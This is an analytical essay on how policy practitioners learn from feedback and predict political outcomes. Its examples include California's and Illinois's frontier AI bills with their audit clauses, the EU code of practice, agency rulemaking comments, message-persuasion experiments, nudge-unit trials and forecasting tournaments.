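Suppose a policy researcher meets with legislative aides, 20% of whom are willing to help him. An aide's thanks after the meeting should barely change his estimate that she is willing. If she arranges a meeting with the legislator, that is strong evidence that she is, but only 10 aides in 100 do so. Of the 20 who are willing, 12 don't, perhaps because the legislator is busy or another bill comes first. If he takes the lack of a meeting as rejection, he will give up on most of his potential allies.

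His record would be more useful if, right after each meeting, he wrote down what he expects the aide to do in the next two weeks. He can observe whether she does it, but not whether he persuaded her. Even so, he is learning to predict only what the aide does next, and she can't make a committee chair schedule a hearing.

### When staff misjudge the public

Practitioners also learn about voters from staff. If several aides say that people in their districts don't care about an issue, a visitor may start repeating this as a fact about the public. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested whether senior congressional staff know what their constituents think. In August 2016 they asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors what percentage of people in their district or state agreed with each of five policies, then compared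 the answers with estimates of local opinion from large surveys.

The staff estimated local opinion badly, with 91% underestimating support for background checks on gun sales and 78% underestimating support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. The estimates used to check their answers also contain some error, but on carbon dioxide 72% of the staff were wrong by more than seven percentage points, roughly the size of that error. Only 101 people from 91 offices responded, a rate of 9.6%. They resembled congressional staff in general on most measures, though Democratic offices were overrepresented.

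These staff had reason to get the answer right, since more than 80% rated constituents' opinions or messages as very or extremely important to the advice they gave. In interviews, staff described logging every call, email and letter in a database and using the totals in recommendations on how to vote. But the database covers only people who contact the office, so it has the problem of selective labels. Even an aide who reads it for years will not learn from it what other constituents think.

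Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues examined four possible explanations for the errors: close elections, the aide's own views, experience in Congress and contact with interest groups. The aide's own views and contact with interest groups were most strongly related to accuracy. Two experiments within the survey support the role of interest groups. In one, which used a method that conceals each person's answer, about 45% of staff indicated that they had changed their opinion of legislation after a group donated to their member's campaign. In the other, staff tended to regard letters from businesses as more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary constituents.

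Experience seems to help with other parts of the job. In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018), Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues use House data from 1994 to 2013 to show that members advance more legislation, and more significant legislation, when they keep more experienced staff. Most of the benefit goes to committee chairs and the newest members. The relationship need not be causal, since effective legislators may be better at keeping good staff. Still, the two studies fit the pattern of fractionated expertise. An aide can see whether bills move or stall, but she rarely gets an accurate measurement of opinion in her district.

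How a practitioner should use an aide's judgment about voters depends on what he wants to predict. If he wants to know how her office will vote, her belief is useful even if it is mistaken, because the office may act on it. If he wants to know how voters would react to an AI law, a good poll is a better guide. He may also have helped to form her view. If several allied groups tell an office that voters want AI regulation, and an aide later repeats this to one of them, that group can easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

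### An audit clause in three bills

Drafts are a better record than meetings because anyone can compare two versions and see what changed. They also change often. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions of one AI bill in the 197 days after Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, or about one every three weeks. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. One clause required developers to have an outside firm audit their compliance. That clause has since appeared in two more bills, and its history shows how much a drafter could have learned along the way.

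| Date | Bill | Audit requirement | Audits start |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 18, 2024 | SB 1047, committee amendments | A certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before a model's use or release | January 1, 2028 |
| August 28–29, 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | A yearly audit of compliance with the law's safety duties | January 1, 2026 |
| July 16, 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments | A yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own safety protocol | 2030 |
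| September 5, 2025 | SB 53, as amended | None | None |
| July 6, 2026 | Illinois SB 315, as signed | A yearly independent audit of compliance | January 1, 2028 |

The first row comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the hearing at which the committee proposed the audit requirement. On August 19, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still gave 2028 as the start of the audits. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), starts them in 2026. It also requires developers to show auditors unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of each audit report.

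Between drafts, the audit clause changed from a condition of releasing a model to a yearly check, and developers had two fewer years to prepare. A drafter who only searched each version for the word "audit" would have missed both changes and concluded that his clause was safe. To learn from drafts, he has to record what a clause requires, of whom and from when.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was in use in a high-risk setting. The committee later quoted the message at length, but none of the quoted passages mentions audits. The veto was a single decision on a long bill, so the drafter of the audit clause learned very little about whether Newsom disliked the audits, approved of them or had not thought about them at all.

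Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly asked developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains why the committee added an audit requirement that July. A working group appointed after the veto had recommended outside assessments. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. It passed the bill 10 to 0, but its explanation gave the drafter more information than the vote, because it showed that people inside the process worried about a shortage of auditors and suggested one way to address that concern.

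By September 5, the bill no longer included the audits. In a second analysis, for a hearing six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal first among 13 changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A unanimous committee vote in July was therefore a poor guide to whether the audit clause would last even two months. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a statement from that summer warning that the bill would "continue to change in response to feedback".

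It is hard to tell what the concession achieved. The two groups the committee had named as outright opponents in July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, were still opposed in September, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic, which would have to comply with the law, now supported it, but could have been responding to any of the changes. At the September hearing, each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), so there was little time for anyone to explain their positions.

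According to the official record in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 on September 12 and the Senate 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29. He had now vetoed a bill that contained audits and signed one that did not. Those decisions are consistent with audits being unacceptable to him, but also with his never having cared about them. To find out which was true, a drafter would have needed to see Newsom's decision on SB 53 with the audits still in it.

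### What Illinois added

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The act requires a yearly audit, restoring a version of the requirement that California had removed from its own text. If the drafter had concluded that audits were politically impossible, he would have been wrong within ten months. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the main way the act goes beyond the laws of California and New York. The rest of the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of those two laws, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

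*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report from the local radio station Rewind 93.5, describes amendments that clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect companies' proprietary information. The amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI. Legislators also moved an effective date from 2027 to 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), most of the resulting act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need an audit until a year later.

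Legislators may be willing to accept an audit requirement if it has precise terms and gives companies time to prepare, but the three bills don't establish this. The version that California dropped would have allowed far more time, so extra time was clearly not enough there. Illinois had a different governor and legislature, and it acted after another year of progress in AI, when large developers already had to follow a similar law in California. Any of these differences could explain the result. The bills are also not independent, since each set of drafters had read the earlier texts. A drafter who treats them as three separate tests of audit clauses will overestimate how much he has learned.

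By the summer of 2026, he could still have learned smaller things with some confidence: that opponents had pressed for changes in California, that a shortage of auditors was a recurring concern, and that auditors' qualifications and access to confidential material needed careful drafting. He could use that knowledge the next time he wrote such a clause. None of it shows whether audits make AI safer, and no Illinois audit will be due before 2028.

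### Successive drafts of the EU code

The European Union produced a more orderly series of drafts. Its AI Act provides for a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The experts published drafts on November 14, 2024, December 19, 2024 and March 11, 2025. The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the May 2 deadline. Participants who commented on each draft waited five weeks for the second draft, 12 for the third and 17 for the final code.

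This schedule gave participants something close to repeated practice on one document. They could predict which passages would change, check the next draft and adjust their arguments. But when hundreds of people comment on a text, it is very hard to tell which comments led to a change. The chairs explained their main changes but didn't answer every submission, so a participant whose wording appeared in the next draft usually couldn't tell how many others had asked for the same thing.

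Drafters could also keep a passage for months and then greatly weaken it. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, meaning a severe, wide-reaching harm that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for developers to consider, and civil-society groups objected. The final code kept four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks. A group that had campaigned on discrimination could count this as a defeat or a partial recovery.

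The final European code generally requires independent evaluators to test the most capable models. It makes an exception if a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, and another for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. The first exception deals with the same shortage of auditors that led California's committee to delay its requirement. Because the shortage came up in both processes, drafters elsewhere have more reason to expect it.

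Even the final text did not settle what companies would do. Meta announced that month that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A participant could have become good at predicting the chairs' revisions without getting any practice at predicting whether companies would accept the result.

### Whether comments change agency rules

American agencies respond more formally. Before issuing a binding rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, accepts comments for a month or two, and later publishes a final rule with an explanation that answers the significant comments. The process may take a year or more, so a specialist sees few complete cases. But he can learn from the explanation that the agency rejected his suggestion because it lacked legal authority or doubted his cost estimate. He can check such a reason and use it in his next comment.

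Researchers can also compare the proposed rule with the final one. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) did this for more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies tended to change final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but found no such relationship for other kinds of commenter. A well-argued comment from a non-profit may therefore not have the effect that a company's would.

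The study is observational, so other explanations remain possible. Businesses may supply technical information that non-profits don't have, or they may put more effort into rules that an agency was already inclined to soften. Comparing a proposal with a final rule also misses anything that happened before the proposal. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), Susan Webb Yackee found evidence that private contact at that stage can affect which rules an agency proposes and keep some off its agenda. A company that got what it wanted before the proposal might submit a comment that changes nothing, and a researcher comparing the texts would conclude that it had no influence.

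Later researchers used software to compare much larger collections of text. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 alongside records of companies' charitable donations. After a company's foundation donated to a non-profit, the non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's. The agency's discussion of the final rule also resembled the company's comment more closely when these non-profits had commented.

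An official who reads similar comments from a manufacturer and a charity may treat their agreement as evidence, wrongly assuming that the two reached the same conclusion independently. An outside practitioner who reads the file can make the same mistake and misjudge which arguments persuade that agency.

A comment may share a lot of vocabulary with an agency's final document even if the agency rejected everything it asked for, because the agency has to describe an objection in order to reject it. A better measure than similarity in wording compares the changes the comment requested with the changes the agency made. This usually takes a reader who understands the rule, so studies with careful coding cover dozens of rules, while studies with automatic comparison can cover thousands.

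### Why matching text does not prove influence

The consultation on the US AI Action Plan gave commenters even less to learn from. The White House accepted comments from February 6 to March 15, 2025, and published the plan that July. Because this was a request for information rather than a proposed rule, there was no draft to compare with the final plan, and officials had no duty to respond to comments.

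The plan recommends exploring location-verification features that could show whether advanced chips had reached countries of concern. If a think tank had asked for this kind of check in its comment, its director might reasonably feel that the comment had worked. Officials could have taken the idea from that comment, but other researchers had already proposed it, and in May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such features. The idea could also have come from discussions inside the government. Ball, who led the drafting, arrived about a month after the comment period had closed.

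Some invented probabilities show how little the match proves. Suppose the recommendation had a 60% chance of appearing in the plan without the comment and a 65% chance with it. If it does appear, the chance that the comment made the difference is

$$\frac{0.65-0.60}{0.65}\approx 8\%$$

assuming that the comment could only help. Now suppose the think tank had also made a strange recommendation, with a 1% chance of appearing on its own and a 6% chance with the comment. The comment adds the same five percentage points, but if this recommendation appears, the chance that the comment was responsible is 5/6, or about 83%.

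A match is therefore better evidence of influence when the idea was unlikely to appear anyway. But unusual recommendations fail 94% of the time, so an organisation that relied on them for clear feedback would see most of its recommendations fail. An organisation could also make its impact report look impressive by recommending what officials already intend to do, which supports Alfour's objection to counting adopted wording as success.

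Exact wording helps a little in judging whether a comment influenced the plan. If the plan had repeated an unusual phrase or a mistake that appeared in one comment and no earlier document, coincidence would be unlikely. But the drafters might still have borrowed the words for a decision they had already made. Dated internal drafts would be stronger evidence, as would a drafter's recollection of changing his mind after reading the comment. Commenters rarely see those drafts, though, and the drafter may misremember or be unwilling to talk.

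The think tank could get some of this information by asking officials. Hearing from an official that nobody read the comment is more useful than finding a page of matching phrases, though officials are less likely to volunteer that information. Before the plan comes out, the think tank could also write down how likely each of its recommendations is to appear, both with the comment and without it. Only the first set of estimates can be scored against the plan, but recording the second makes it harder for the director to decide afterwards that he was responsible for every success.

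### How political knowledge expires

Much of what a practitioner learns from these signals concerns particular people. He knows, for example, that one aide is serious when she asks for bill text, while another asks everyone for it. If a quarter of his contacts leave their jobs each year, only 42% remain after three years (0.75³). Some will take useful jobs elsewhere, but he'll have to learn how their replacements behave. A junior ML researcher who changes laboratories also has to learn new habits and tools, but the relationship between a model's size and the compute needed to train it stays the same.

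A change of administration can make much of a practitioner's knowledge obsolete at once. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, and Newsom's veto message cited the work of the institute, then less than a year old, as an example of an evidence-based approach. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. A practitioner who had spent 2024 learning which arguments the institute's staff found persuasive could not assume the same arguments would work there a year later.

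A change of policy can also cut off feedback before it arrives. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips worldwide and invited comments until May 15. On May 13 the Commerce Department, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule. Anyone who had spent those four months preparing a detailed comment on the rule's country tiers learned almost nothing about the quality of their work.

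Even a clear result can soon be out of date. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have largely blocked states from enforcing AI laws. MultiState warned at the time that the idea could return. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A drafter who had taken the vote to mean that federal interference could be ignored would have had to reconsider after about five months.

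Knowledge of procedure tends to stay useful longer than knowledge of what a particular official will accept. California's Assembly sent SB 53 back to committee because its rules allow this when members amend a bill substantially on the floor, and that rule will matter even to drafters who never work with Wiener. The concern about qualified auditors lasted through three bills and a European code because it came from a practical problem rather than one official's preferences. Newsom cannot run for a third term, and Californians will elect his successor in November 2026, so a drafter who has learned to predict his vetoes can use that skill only until he leaves office in January 2027.

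## Tests of whether political and policy practitioners can predict effects

Policy practitioners sometimes predict one person's public decisions, as when a drafter learns to predict a governor's vetoes. They also predict how larger groups will behave, such as which argument will win over voters, how many people will respond to a government letter, or whether a parliament will pass a bill this year. Researchers have compared practitioners' predictions about such groups with measured results. Most of these tests come from election campaigns, public services and intelligence work, and some resemble AI governance much more closely than others.

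### Which message will persuade people

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested 172 messages about 21 political issues. These were real messages from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). One argued for legalising marijuana by citing a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans supported it.

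To measure the messages' effects, the team randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or no messages, then asked for their opinions. Separately, 1,524 practitioners made 22,763 predictions about how well the messages would work, and 21,247 members of the public made 63,442 predictions. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, and 91% of them said they were directly involved in developing messages.

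Both groups did barely better than chance. The practitioners estimated more realistically how little an average message changes people's minds, but after Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Practitioners with long experience or expertise on the issue were not noticeably more accurate. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* reports, from an interview with Broockman, that the practitioners also disagreed with one another, so they don't seem to have shared a mistaken theory of persuasion that a good textbook could correct. The ML experts who compared pairs of research ideas disagreed in much the same way.

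Noise in the measurements may have lowered everyone's measured accuracy. The experiment produced 67,215 responses. If the team had divided them evenly among the 172 messages and one control group per issue, each group would have had about 350. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points before any statistical adjustment, and political messages usually change opinion by less than that. Some of the apparent winners were probably not the best messages, which would have pushed a skilled forecaster's score toward chance. Noise would also shrink a real gap between practitioners and the public, though it should not have hidden a large one.

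Experience might teach practitioners little about which messages work because a campaign uses dozens of them at once, voters rarely know which ones changed their minds, and the election happens only once. Someone who writes a voter guide for the winning side can't tell from the result whether a particular paragraph helped.

The test is most relevant to claims about the public, such as the belief that voters will care more about AI if advocates talk about jobs instead of extinction. Advocates should probably not trust such a belief if they hold it on instinct. The results are much less relevant to García Martínez's meetings with parliamentarians. She can watch one person react, answer an objection and see what that person does afterwards, while the practitioners in the test had to predict the average response of thousands of strangers to a written text.

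### Buying the feedback

Campaigns that can't predict which message will work can pay for experiments to find out. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people during the 2018 and 2020 elections. Each person watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

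The average advertisement increased support by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After removing variation due to chance, Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect. Advertisements 50% more persuasive than average are therefore fairly common, and a campaign that will show an advertisement to millions of people has good reason to look for one.

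Hewitt and colleagues then simulated how many votes a campaign for the US Senate would gain by testing its advertisements. They assumed that advertising normally costs $200 per vote, that each advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, and that each test subject costs $2.50. They also allowed for campaigns sometimes choosing the wrong advertisement because they tested on a limited number of people.

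| Advertising budget | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

The figure for extra votes already accounts for the money spent on tests, which is roughly 10% to 13% of the budget at the best level of spending. For a $1 million campaign, $110,000 would pay for four advertisements and 20,000 test subjects. Richer campaigns gain proportionally more because a test costs the same however many people later see the winning advertisement.

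The simulation assumes that effects in a survey shrink by the same proportion for every advertisement once it reaches real voters. As far as Hewitt and colleagues know, nobody has tested this assumption. If the effects of some advertisements fade quickly while those of others last, a campaign could pick the wrong one. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the team analysed every experiment that met its criteria, so it could not have left out the disappointing ones.

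A campaign that buys these results learns which of its current advertisements works, but it may not learn much about the next election. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features that academics or campaign staff thought important, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger, high production quality or an explicit request to vote for the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether each feature predicted success in the same direction in every set of elections for which they had data. Only one of the 39 checks gave a consistent and statistically significant result. In 2020, "pushier" advertisements did more to improve viewers' opinion of the candidate, but even this pattern did not hold for voting intentions.

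The cues that campaigners talk about have low validity, in Kahneman and Klein's sense. Someone who had seen the results of every test from 2018 would have had a good sense of how much advertisements differ but little idea which ones would do best in 2020. Other cues might have worked better, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. There is some evidence that results hold for months, since policy advertisements that did well in one test tended to do well when researchers retested them half a year later. Test results therefore seem to hold long enough for campaigners to use them, but not long enough for campaigners to develop reliable intuition from them.

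An AI advocacy group could buy the same kind of feedback, though a small one might struggle to afford it. Suppose the group wants to know which of two messages persuades more people to support an AI law that about half the public already supports. It needs about 1,570 people per message to detect a five-point difference, by the same formula that gives the number of training runs in an ML experiment (here σ is 0.5). At $2.50 per person, that would cost $7,840 in total. Detecting a two-point difference takes 9,800 people per message, or $49,000. Asking people about their views beforehand would reduce these numbers. Testing isn't yet routine even among political professionals. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* reports that only 53% of the practitioners in the Broockman study said they often used rigorous tests. Grow Progress has an interest in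 the point because it sells such tests, but the figure comes from the study.

### How large an effect will be

Practitioners predict the size of an effect better when they have seen a complete record of similar ones. The best evidence comes from "nudge units", government teams that try to change people's behaviour with small adjustments such as a clearer letter or a well-timed reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 randomised trials from two of the largest units in the United States, with more than 23 million people in total. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%.

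Before anyone had published this average, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people to predict it. The detailed results are in the 2020 working paper by DellaVigna and Linos:

| Forecasters | Number of people | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who had never run a field experiment | 86 | 5.0 points |
| Researchers who had run at least five | 42 | 3.5 points |
| Nudge-unit staff | 28 | 1.95 points |

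The nudge unit staff were much more accurate than the other forecasters, although as far as DellaVigna and Linos know, neither unit had calculated its own average before. The most natural explanation is that the staff had learned from what they saw at work. But people who are good at estimating effects may also be more likely to get jobs in nudge units, and the comparison covers only three groups of volunteers, recruited through email lists and Twitter.

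A trial took about 11 months from planning to final analysis, so someone who worked on one at a time would see only a handful of results in five years. However, the two units had run 165 trials by July 2019, and staff could also learn from their colleagues' trials. The units recorded every result, including failures.

Researchers who relied on academic journals saw a less representative set of results. The published trials that DellaVigna and Linos examined had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points, more than six times the figure for the nudge units. They estimate that researchers were one-tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial if none of its results were statistically significant. This is another case of selective labels, and it may explain why reading more of the literature could make a careful person's expectations less accurate.

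When DellaVigna and Linos asked the staff to predict the average effect in the published trials, the median forecast was 3.3 points, far below the actual 8.7. But after correcting for selective publication, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that the true average effect of those nudges was about 3.9 points, with a standard error of 1.9. The staff's forecast may therefore have been roughly right about the nudges' true effect.

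Each forecaster also predicted the effects of three nudges drawn from a set of 14, which tested whether forecasters could tell which nudges would work best, as well as predict the average effect. The median predictions rose somewhat with the measured effects, but the relationship was not statistically significant (t = 1.39), and it was about the same for experienced and inexperienced forecasters. In a simple comparison across 14 nudges, a t-statistic of 1.39 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. The correlation would have to exceed 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, so the forecasters may have had some skill that the test was too small to confirm.

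AI governance practitioners make a similar estimate when they predict how many companies will submit incident reports under a new rule, or how much an audit will cost. However, nobody has a file of 126 comparable AI rules with measured results. Practitioners could look at reporting rules in other industries, but they would have to judge which were similar enough, and they would hear more about the famous successes and disasters than about the rules that changed nothing.

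### Choosing between programmes

Larger tests of whether people can predict which programmes will work best have given mixed results. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a "megastudy", an experiment that tests many programmes at once on the same population. Thirty scientists, in small teams, designed 54 four-week programmes to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful one gave members a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would be the most effective.

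Forecasters in other studies have done better. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics are more specific, and practitioners more sensitive, in forecasting interventions*, collected 14,076 forecasts from 1,181 people about whether various interventions would reduce hostility between Americans of different parties, or support for undemocratic practices and political violence. An experiment on 32,059 people then tested 75 of these possible effects. Academics and practitioners both predicted the results better than members of the public.

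Practitioners identified a larger share of the interventions that worked (higher sensitivity), while academics identified a larger share of those that didn't (higher specificity). Some of this difference could come from practitioners being more optimistic, since a person who predicts that everything will work has perfect sensitivity without knowing anything. But general optimism can't explain why practitioners were also better at predicting which interventions would perform best, or why both groups predicted better than the public.

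For an organisation with little money, the choice of adviser may depend on whether backing a bad idea or missing a good one would cost more. A group that can afford to test ten ideas might prefer a practitioner's list, because it can drop the failures later. A group that has to commit to one idea without testing it may prefer the academic who rejects more bad ideas.

In the study *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. Academics and behavioural-science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. The forecasts were correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects.

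These findings appear to conflict with the failure of Broockman's practitioners. One possible reason is that Chu and colleagues' interventions differed a lot from each other, whereas two voter-guide messages on the same issue may have nearly equal effects, which would make them harder to rank. If so, an experienced AI policy adviser might be able to tell a promising campaign from a hopeless one but not pick the better of two similar slogans. This is a guess, because no study has tested the same practitioners on both tasks.

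### Whether an event will happen by a date

Political forecasts have a poor reputation, largely because of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he asked 284 specialists to estimate the probabilities of events such as changes of government. They did little better than simple rules or well-informed amateurs, and they did worst on distant events. Tetlock called the more accurate specialists "foxes", because they drew on many sources and perspectives, and the less accurate ones "hedgehogs", because they approached most questions with one big idea.

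Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The questions were about world events, and most had answers within a year. Thousands of volunteers took part through the Good Judgment Project, which he helped lead. They gave probabilities, updated them as news arrived, and received a score when each question closed.

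Tournaments often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

$$(p-o)^2$$

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that two drafters had made a forecast in July 2025, when a California committee voted 10 to 0 for the version of SB 53 with audits. One gave an 80% chance that the signed law would require audits, and the other gave 40%. Since the law did not require them, the first scored 0.64 and the second 0.16. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. One question shows almost nothing about either drafter, but an average over a hundred would reward people who were confident when they were right and cautious when they were not.

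Some people in the tournament were consistently good at forecasting. The project called the top 2% of each year's forecasters "superforecasters", and Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that about 70% of them stayed in the top group the next year. If their success had been pure luck, only about 2% would have stayed.

The tournament also provided unusually good evidence that training improves forecasting, because the researchers assigned some forecasters to it at random. Those who received less than an hour of instruction in probability and common mistakes were 6% to 11% more accurate than those who received none. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes similar benefits from structured analogies, a method in which experts list past situations that resemble the present one and rate how similar each is before making a prediction.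 The method raised accuracy from 32% to 46% when experts predicted decisions in eight conflicts. A policy practitioner could use it to predict how a legislature will treat an AI bill, although there may be few suitable precedents.

Professionals can forecast well in their ordinary work too. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence analysts' reports with what happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied.

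That result is surprising because Shanteau classed intelligence analysts among the poor performers. Fractionated expertise may explain it, because the Canadian analysts forecast in their own field and chose which forecasts to include in their reports. They could leave out a question that nobody could answer, whereas tournament organizers set the questions for everyone. Senior analysts may have improved through experience, but less accurate colleagues may also have left or not been promoted.

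*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites the Canadian study as a reason to doubt the generally negative view of analysts. However, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the profession's training methods come largely from the opinions of respected insiders, and that agencies have not tested these methods systematically. An agency can therefore employ good forecasters without knowing what made them good, and some of the training methods may even make analysis worse.

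### Forecasting one's own project

The analysts and the volunteers in the tournament were predicting events that they mostly couldn't affect. Policy practitioners often need to predict whether their own projects will succeed, and a study of medicine suggests that this is harder. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared the forecasts of doctors who were running trials with what happened in those trials:

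| Outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The trial achieved its main result | 60% | 43% |
| It recruited enough patients | 79% | 43% |
| It finished on time | 72% | 13% |

The doctors' predictions of whether their trials would finish on time had an average Brier score of 0.52, about twice as bad as saying 50% every time. They had more information about their trials than almost anyone else, but they may have focused on their plans and paid too little attention to how often such plans fall behind.

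The doctors could still tell the better trials from the worse ones to some extent. Given one trial that achieved its main result and one that didn't, the doctor in charge of the successful trial would have been more optimistic about 77% of the time. The nudge-unit staff, by contrast, estimated the average effect well but were not shown to be able to rank individual nudges. A funder could use the doctors' forecasts by keeping their order and lowering all of them, given enough past forecasts to know by how much.

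The director of an AI advocacy group is in a position similar to the doctors'. He knows his bill, his allies and the committee chair, and he has to sound confident to keep donors and staff committed. If he says the bill has a 70% chance of passing this year, the first question is how often comparable bills have passed. A forecast from someone outside the campaign would also help, because outsiders have less reason to be optimistic.

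### What would count as a test for AI policy

None of these studies scored forecasts about AI policy, so they don't show whether the skill people showed on other political questions would carry over to a field where the technology, the companies and the officials in charge all change quickly. The Commerce Department's decision to abandon its chip-export rule two days before comments closed would have been hard to forecast in January 2025, when a different administration was in office.

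AI policy produces many events that could be used to score forecasts. A forecaster could have given probabilities that Newsom would veto SB 1047, that the European Commission would publish its code of practice by the May 2 deadline, or that Meta would sign it. All three questions had clear answers within about a year. A think tank could also have someone outside the team check every prediction in its memos, as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian reports. The memos would need to contain probabilities, because a statement that a bill has "a real chance" is too vague to score.

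## What evaluations of finished policies can show

A think tank that scores its forecasts can find out whether its staff are good at predicting events. To find out whether its work did any good, it must also establish whether its advocacy changed the policy, whether the policy changed what companies or governments did, and whether the changed behaviour made anyone safer or better off.

The answer to each question is usually a range, and the uncertainty grows when the answers are multiplied. Suppose a campaign raised the chance that a law would pass by 2 to 10 percentage points, the law reduces a dangerous practice by 10% to 40%, and that practice accounts for 5% to 50% of the risk of a serious accident. Multiplying the low figures gives an expected reduction in risk of 0.01%, and multiplying the high ones gives 2%. The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so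 a fairer range, if the errors are independent, is about 0.03% to 0.7%. The top of that range is still more than 20 times the bottom, although none of the three estimates was uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

### What happened to 98 issues

People who study lobbying often pick famous cases, which leaves out most of the failures. To include failures, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, sampled organisations from US lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue that had crossed his or her desk. This gave them 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to the fees that a health programme pays social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for about four years, starting between 1999 and 2002.

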